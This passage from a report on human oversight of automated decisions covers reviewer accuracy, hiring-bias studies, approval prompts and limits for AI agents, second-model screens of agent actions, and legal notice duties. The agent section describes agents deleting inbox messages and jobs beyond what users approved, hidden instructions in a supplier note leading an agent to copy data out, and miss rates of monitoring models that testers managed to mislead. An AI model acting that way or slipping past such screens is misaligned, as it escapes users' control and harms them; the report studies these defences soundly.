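The most encouraging field evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

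| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from the later search | 0.876 |

Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to use the AI list, and the jobs where they used it may have differed in kind from those where they didn't. The AI's own ratio was 0.710 on the jobs where they used its list and 0.699 across all jobs, so it must have been roughly 0.68 on the rest. This gap of about three points existed before recruiters did anything, and it could explain most of the hybrid method's four-point advantage.

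The recruiters' picks from the AI's list raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791. This improvement is harder to attribute to other causes, because both figures cover the same jobs. The recruiters couldn't see names, photos or genders, which Jobindex hides. However, the ratio compares women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so equal treatment wouldn't necessarily produce a ratio of 1.

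The Danish recruiters also had a different task from most reviewers. They looked at more than 100 CVs for a typical job, contacted about 23 people, and could search for candidates the AI had missed. They weren't approving or rejecting a finished decision. An employer can't expect the same result from a manager who gets a ranked list and an "approve" button.

### How the referral rule affects the reviewer

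Formulas for deciding which cases to refer to a human reviewer usually treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *Too Much of the Same* that it can depend on which cases the system refers. They tested three referral methods. On a set of chest X-rays in which the rarer category made up about 3% of the training images, the methods referred 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare ones. This is sensible if the system is least reliable on rare cases, but it means the reviewer sees a much higher share of rare cases than the full caseload contains.

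In an experiment on how an unbalanced queue affects people's accuracy, 226 participants sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. Participants correctly identified about 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced group, but only 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth ones. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they made up most of the queue. In both unbalanced groups, people were less accurate on the kind of galaxy they saw more often.

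Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a mix of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row. In the unbalanced groups, participants who changed their answer after a long streak were more likely to be wrong. Their explanation came from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were amateurs who got no feedback.

If the effect carries over to benefits, caseworkers whose queue consists mostly of valid claims may start refusing some of them because so many approvals in a row seem suspicious. An agency should therefore measure caseworkers' accuracy on the queue they will actually get. It could also tell them that most of the claims are valid, a remedy that Pesenti and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

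### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to protect the public from errors and bias in algorithms.
2. People are mostly unable to provide that protection. They accept wrong outputs, override correct ones, and add biases of their own.
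3. An oversight rule nevertheless makes an algorithm look safe, so agencies can adopt flawed tools and shift the blame for mistakes to the front-line staff who use them.
4. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review the plan and reject it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human reviewers.

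There is good evidence against the claim that people can't do what the policies ask, although the hiring experiments support it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a tool to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, they had information from the call itself. The German radiologists who responded to alerts also worked well with their AI system. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, but Green's conclusion needs only the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can.

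Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as preventing discrimination. A claimant may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person even if that doesn't make the average decision more accurate. But that is a weak defence of having a reviewer who never speaks to the claimant, and it isn't fair to hold reviewers accountable for decisions they had no real chance to change. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability.

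The claim about legitimacy is the hardest to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. The court in *Loomis* allowed judges to use a secret risk score partly because they could disregard it, which fits Green's account. But without the rule, some agencies might have adopted the same tools with no reviewer.

Green's demand for proof could hold machines to a stricter standard than people, since agencies don't usually have to prove that their caseworkers are accurate before letting them decide alone. A strict rule could therefore preserve a human process that is worse than the algorithm. The best answer is to test the caseworkers and the algorithm on the same past cases. Where the right answers are unknown, as in most hiring, neither side can prove much, so whoever bears the burden of proof will lose. The agency should bear it, as employers do under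 California's SB 947, because it can collect the evidence.

### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For high-risk recruitment tools, these duties apply from December 2027.

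These requirements mostly cover what a reviewer is able to do. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could supply a clear display and an override button and still have reviewers who do more harm than good. Regulators could cite the word "effectively" to ask for evidence of results, and a deployer that has measured its reviewers' performance will be much better able to provide it.

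When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each person independently accepts 70% of wrong matches, both will accept 49% of them. But if they make the same mistakes because they are comparing the same two similar faces, the second check will catch almost none of the errors the first one missed.

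### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who records a view before seeing the AI's output can't simply copy it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think, with 199 participants. Together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a deployer that chooses an interface by user preference may pick the wrong one.

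However, people become attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

Judging first can make the result worse when the system is accurate. Suppose it raises the reviewer's catch rate in the opening example from 30% to 50%, but also raises the spoil rate from 2% to 4%. The reviewer fixes 25 of the 50 errors but spoils 38 correct outputs, leaving 63 errors instead of 54. Sending disagreements to a second reviewer could prevent some of these errors.

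### More time per case

Nobody can review a file in 1.2 seconds, the time ProPublica reported for doctors at Cigna. It is less clear how much extra time helps once a reviewer has had time to read the file. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent ten seconds longer with the bad AI and were no more accurate than the tool alone. But they chose how long to spend, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an employer gave everyone more time.

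At Jobindex, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rose at each stage as recruiters examined candidates more closely. When recruiters used the AI list, the ratio was 0.734 for the candidates they saw, 0.783 for those whose details they opened, and 0.854 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to greater scrutiny, which is plausible, but the stages differ in more than the time recruiters spent on each candidate.

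A deployer can test whether extra time helps by randomly giving some reviewers half as many cases and comparing how often each group catches errors and spoils correct outputs. Longer reviews require many staff hours. At six minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 cases takes 100 hours, so a reviewer who catches 15 errors spends almost seven hours per error caught, without accounting for the correct outputs they spoil.

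### Authority to depart from the output

Reviewers need to know that they may disagree without being punished. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals and found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Participants in the experiment were free to choose anyone, but that freedom alone didn't help, and they used it partly to favour the kinds of people they preferred. The Allegheny staff had less freedom, because some overrides needed a supervisor's approval, yet they departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. Their knowledge of the case may therefore have mattered more than how easily they could override the tool.

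Under a sensible rule, reviewers could depart from an output without permission but would have to name the fact that justified it. A colleague can check a reason like "The applicant did this job for three years under another title", whereas "Not a good fit" could hide the preferences that Gaudeul and colleagues found. The employer should ask for the same kind of reason when a reviewer agrees with a rejection, or agreeing will become the easy option.

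### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to give, but there is little evidence that they work. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate, and showed them that it favoured men and Germans. The tool still shifted their choices. Everyone who used the tool got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have been worse without the warning.

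Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention closer to workplace bias training. Before screening the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants were about 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the usual stereotype for the job. But the individual comparisons behind that figure weren't statistically significant, and participants took the test only minutes before the task, so employers have little reason to expect the same effect from a yearly course.

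Reviewers can act on a specific warning, such as "this tool misses experience gained abroad, so check the employment history." A general warning like "this tool may be biased" doesn't help them identify which outputs are wrong. To write a specific warning, the deployer has to find out where its system fails.

### Planted errors

A deployer can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding closed cases with known answers to the queue and attaching wrong outputs to some of them. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

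The sample of planted errors has to be fairly large. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 12% to 54%. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. A deployer can reach a large enough sample sooner by pooling results across a team, though this will hide differences between reviewers.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Pesenti and colleagues point out that later studies found the same problem in airport security and breast screening. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers become more likely to miss them. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another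 face the same problem.

But making errors more common mainly makes people quicker to report an error, not better at telling errors from correct outputs. A reviewer who gets many planted errors may therefore catch more real errors but also wrongly change more correct outputs. The deployer should also add closed cases with correct outputs, so that it can measure how often reviewers do each.

### Why an override rate proves nothing

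Many organisations track how often reviewers override the system, since their software already records it. But Anna and Ben, the two reviewers in the earlier hiring example, relied on the tool to very different degrees even though they had the same override rate. Reviewers with the same override rate can also leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected. In this section's opening example, the reviewer overrides 34 of 1,000 outputs, and the table compares that reviewer with two others who also override 34.

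| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of errors, spoils 2% of correct outputs | 34 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Overrides only wrong outputs | 34 | 34 | 0 | 16 |
| Overrides at random | 34 | 2 | 32 | 80 |

A rising override rate may mean that the system has got worse, or that reviewers have heard that managers want more overrides. Colorado's October draft could encourage employers to push for overrides, because departures from the system's output counted in the employer's favour. An employer could ask each manager to override a few outputs a month to satisfy its lawyers, without any benefit to applicants.

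To find out whether the overrides help, the deployer can give the 34 files to a second person who sees neither the output nor the first reviewer's decision. At six minutes a file, this takes less than three and a half hours. If the second person is reliable, they will reach the same decision as the reviewer in about 15 cases, showing that more than half of the overrides were mistakes. The deployer will still need to plant errors to learn about the 35 wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted.

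## How do limits and approvals work for AI agents that take actions?

An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools, which might let it read emails, transfer money or delete files. A caseworker reviewing a benefit claim sees one AI output, usually before it takes effect, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, and some may take effect before anyone reviews them. Most of these actions matter little, but some are irreversible, and a series of individually harmless actions can have a combined effect that nobody approved.

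### Limits on a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The shop first chooses the *permitted actions*. The agent can read orders, check courier records, email customers and refund an order to the card used to pay for it, but it has no tool for sending money anywhere else.

Software outside the model has to enforce this list, because the model may not follow a written instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and passes on, blocks or holds each request. If several rules match a request, the program applies the strictest, and if none match, it asks the user.

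The shop then sets *spending limits* of $50 per order without approval and $2,000 a day in total. The $50 limit has to apply to the order rather than the payment, or the agent could pay a $200 claim in four parts. A *rate limit* of ten refunds an hour reduces how much the shop can lose before anyone notices a fault. If staff check the refunds every three hours, the agent can pay out at most 30 × $50 = $1,500 between checks. These limits also delay honest customers. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, the eleventh customer that hour has to wait even if the claim is clearly valid.

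Larger refunds need *approval before an irreversible step*. The agent prepares the refund, and the software holds it until an employee has checked the amount, the customer and the reason. The approval should cover only that exact payment, so the agent needs new approval if it changes the amount.

The agent should also stop and ask when its instructions are unclear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A refund agent could make the same mistake when a customer has two open orders.

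| Request | What happens |
|---|---|
| $30 for a parcel that the courier reports as lost | The agent pays |
| $30 after the day's refunds have reached $2,000 | The refund waits for an employee |
| $120 for a damaged lamp | The agent prepares the refund and an employee approves or rejects it |
| "Refund my order", from a customer with two orders | The agent asks which order |
| A refund to a friend's bank account | The agent can't do it |

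### When each step looks harmless

An agent can stay within all these limits and still overpay. If it refunds a lost $40 parcel, sends a $40 replacement and adds a $10 voucher, each step costs less than $50, but the customer gets $90. A running total for each order would catch this if it included replacements and vouchers.

Other combinations of actions are harder to catch because they don't involve a sum. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the user can't see the problem from the request.

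Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
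| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and that prompt took twice as long to read as the short one. Unsafe requests are much rarer in real use than the one in two in this test, which makes them easier to miss.

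### What people do with approval prompts

The largest published counts of how often users approve an agent's actions come from companies that sell coding agents, so they describe programmers, and each company is measuring its own product. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

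An approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how carefully people check. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk.

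Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt to run a script may show only the script's name, so the user approves the code without seeing it.

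Users' habits also change with experience. In a separate Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary by Cosmic, a software company. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, according to another summary, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. They seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble. That can work for a programmer who can restore an earlier version of a file, but an employee watching the refund agent may notice a mistaken payment only after the agent has sent it.

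The same study found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists Claude Code's most common reasons for stopping: to offer a choice of approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) and clarify vague requests (13%). However, an agent won't stop to ask when it is confident but wrong, such as when it picks the wrong order.

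### Letting a second model screen the actions

A deployer can have a second AI model check actions and send only a few to a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can edit certain files but can't use the network. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, another model approves or denies the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

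*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the second model reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

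Anthropic's screen skips actions such as reading files and editing the current project. For the rest, a model first runs a fast filter designed to block too much. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, reasoning step by step. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

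Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone would have blocked 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 40 for both stages. But among dangerous actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

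| Screen | Who measured it | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier version | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Anthropic, earlier version | Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic, with a research vendor | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the screen | 7% |
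| OpenAI | OpenAI | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Artificial attacks using instructions hidden in content | 0.7% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

In the tester experiment, Anthropic's screen blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused only 6 that the screen allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the screen. This comparison is weaker evidence because the users and tasks in the two groups may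 have differed.

These results support using a screen instead of inattentive human approval, but they don't show that a screen is better than careful review. Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that people who check every action carefully would arguably be worse off with the screen. OpenAI's reviewer also can't see harmful actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

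### Testing the agent and its reviewer together

All these error rates describe one part of the process. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose testing the agent and its human reviewers as one system. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. The deployer sets a target for the share of cases that must end correctly, then looks for the cheapest review rule that meets it:

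reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

One test of confidence thresholds used 750 clinical audits, in which 16 AI systems searched patient records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system output a confidence level with its answer, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The threshold was chosen on half the cases and tested on the other half, with a target of 76%.

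| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, on the first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of accepted cases (calculated from the other figures) | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability of the whole process | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest clinician accuracy that would still meet the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The size of the gap depends partly on which confidence values each system used. Gemini 3.1 Pro used so few values that the only threshold meeting the target sent every case to a clinician.

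READY also requires a margin for chance. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it failed because the lower end of its estimated range was 72.5%.

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but the experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt this. When they assumed 80% instead, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53% to 76%. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful to a deployer, because it can test whether its staff reach that figure.

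The trial also covered only finished work. If an employee rejects a refund halfway through a task, the agent does something else next, so the shop can't test a new approval rule on old records. It has to run or simulate the agent under each rule. Chatrath and colleagues leave that to future work.

### "Cannot determine" is an answer

In the clinical audits, an agent could answer "yes", "no", or "cannot determine" if data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous. "Cannot determine" was the correct answer in 150 of the 750 cases. READY separates this answer from the decision to send finished work to a reviewer, which depends on the agent's confidence in whatever answer it gave.

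Suppose a courier's record shows a delivery, the customer says nothing arrived, and there is no photo. The refund agent may be 95% confident that there isn't enough evidence to decide. That is a complete answer, and the shop can ask the courier for more evidence. If the agent instead recommends a refund with 55% confidence, it has given a definite answer, but an employee should probably check it.

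Sending every "cannot determine" answer to a clinician did not waste reviews, contrary to what Chatrath and colleagues expected. Across their tests, a rule that did this and used confidence for the other answers sent 48.9% of cases to review on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. "Cannot determine" answers were right 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite answers. The rule might still waste reviews in future if agents get better at recognising missing evidence, because it would keep sending their correct answers to clinicians. For now, a deployer can reasonably use both the type of answer and the confidence as triggers for review.

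### Many prompts or few

Each extra approval prompt may make people less careful with the others. Suppose the refund agent takes 200 actions a day, 4 of them harmful and spread evenly. An employee who reviews them all and catches harmful actions at the rates in Anthropic's experiment (17% for the first 50 and 5% after that) would stop about 0.3 a day. If a screen picks out 20 actions that include 3 of the harmful ones, the employee would stop about 0.5 a day while reading a tenth as many prompts.

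If the software blocked those 20 actions, it would stop all 3 harmful ones but also 17 harmless ones. Sending flagged actions to someone who approves almost everything loses most of the screen's benefit. The prompt should at least explain why the screen flagged the action, and the employee should have time to check it.

Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Some reviewed every action themselves, some relied on a model's review, and others set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people reviewed each action. Participants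 chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules.

Approving a plan is another way to reduce interruptions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more critically than single commands. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. A plan to "resolve the customer's complaint" leaves the agent to choose how much to spend, so the spending limits have to stay in place after approval.

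The shop could ask for approval only before irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, which would mean about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. A refund agent would need more prompts because its main job is paying people. The shop could reduce the number by delaying small refunds for an hour, so employees can cancel mistakes without approving every payment.

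## What must affected people be told, and when?

A customer whose refund request is rejected by an AI agent may assume an employee read the complaint and never ask for a human review. Several laws therefore require deployers to inform people before using a system, when announcing a decision, or on request. People need advance notice to avoid an automated decision, but a refusal can be explained only after it has happened.

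### Before use

California has the most detailed rules on advance notice. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, a law firm's summary, lists what the notice has to cover:

- the purpose for which the business uses the technology
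- how to opt out, or how to appeal to a human reviewer if the business doesn't have to offer an opt-out
- the right to see information about the technology's use, and how to exercise it
- the ban on retaliating against people who use their rights
- how the technology reaches a decision, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Under this *human appeal exception*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and consider any information the person sends. Employers also don't have to offer the opt-out for hiring decisions if they use the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

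Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications, and 100 of the applicants would opt out if they could. If the lender let them, loan officers would have to decide those 100 cases. Under the exception, the system decides all 1,000. If it refuses 300 people and a fifth of them appeal, the officers review only 60 cases, and everyone the system approves gets a quick answer. The exception is worse for people who wanted to opt out and whom the system refuses. A person considers their case only if they appeal, and that reviewer already knows the system's answer.

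In the EU, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes solely automated decisions to tell people so in advance and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls this advance information the *general explanation* in its April 2026 draft guidance on explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority expects it to cover every category of personal data that the system may use and the overall weight of each factor.

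Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires less information but covers more decisions. If a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that they are subject to its use. The article doesn't require the deployer to give reasons or offer an opt-out.

Colorado's SB 26-189 also covers assistive use. Before a tool materially influences a decision, the deployer must give clear and conspicuous notice that it uses the tool, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent link or posting near the transaction is enough.

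Australia's duty is the least direct. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The policy must list the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute. A rejected jobseeker who reads the policy could learn that the employer uses screening software, but not whether the software contributed to their rejection.

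### With the decision or soon after

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires deployers that make automated decisions about people to give them information about those decisions. In its draft guidance, the ICO interprets this as information about the particular outcome, so repeating a privacy notice isn't enough. A lender that refuses a loan, for example, might need to tell the applicant what data it processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors the system identified. The lender must also explain how to comment on the decision, contest it or obtain human intervention. The ICO recommends explaining this when the lender gives the decision.

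Colorado gives the deployer 30 days after a decision with an adverse outcome. That includes refusals, and also terms so much worse than other people's that they are likely to limit someone's access to a service. The notice must contain:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the role the tool played in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used
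- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and to ask for human review

A jobseeker could therefore learn about an AI ranking after the employer has filled the post. The right to correct data covers factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. So a borrower could correct a wrong income figure but would have to request a review to get a new decision. The deployer must offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

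Colorado's Act entitles some people to less information than others. It treats insurers that are subject to a separate state law on algorithms as compliant. Health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law usually need only give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies".

Two other state laws add notices at this stage. California's SB 947 requires notice when an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 provides for notices about automated decisions.

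US credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusals long before they used AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. These duties apply whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision.

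### On request

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request the same "meaningful information about the logic involved" after a decision. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

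The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the algorithm meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

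The Dutch draft turns this into a *specific explanation*. Hogan Lovells lists three parts: the personal data that were factors in the decision, the essential elements of the algorithm (such as the weights applied in the person's case and any intermediate scores), and how the data relate to the decision. The organisation has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that deployers base on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

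AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That is probably correct for solely automated decisions. But the GDPR doesn't clearly give anyone a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision based on an AI output. Article 86 may therefore matter most to people affected by decisions that a human helped make.

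### When the deployer claims that a person decided

The last column of the table shows what happens to each duty if a person really does weigh the output before deciding.

| Duty | Applies from | If a person makes the decision using the output |
|---|---|---|
| US reasons for credit refusals | Already in force | Still applies |
| GDPR Articles 13–15, information about the logic | 25 May 2018 | Guaranteed only for solely automated decisions |
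| UK GDPR Article 22C | 5 February 2026 | Doesn't apply |
| Australian privacy policies | 10 December 2026 | Still applies if the program's part is substantial and direct |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Doesn't apply if the reviewer meets the three conditions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Still applies if the output materially influenced the decision |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Applies if the employer primarily relied on the output |
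| EU AI Act Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 | Still applies |
| EU AI Act Article 86 | Probably 2 December 2027 | Still applies if the decision rests on the output |

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply because it is in a different chapter from the duties that the EU postponed. It arguably applies already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

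Suppose a British lender has an employee spend ten seconds confirming each refusal its system makes. If the lender believes this is meaningful human involvement, it will conclude that Article 22C doesn't apply and send a short refusal letter. The lender may be wrong in law, but the applicant won't learn that from the letter. To complain about the missing explanation, the applicant first has to suspect that the review was only nominal. The ICO's recruitment findings suggest that deployers often make this mistake, which leaves the people who most need notice without it.

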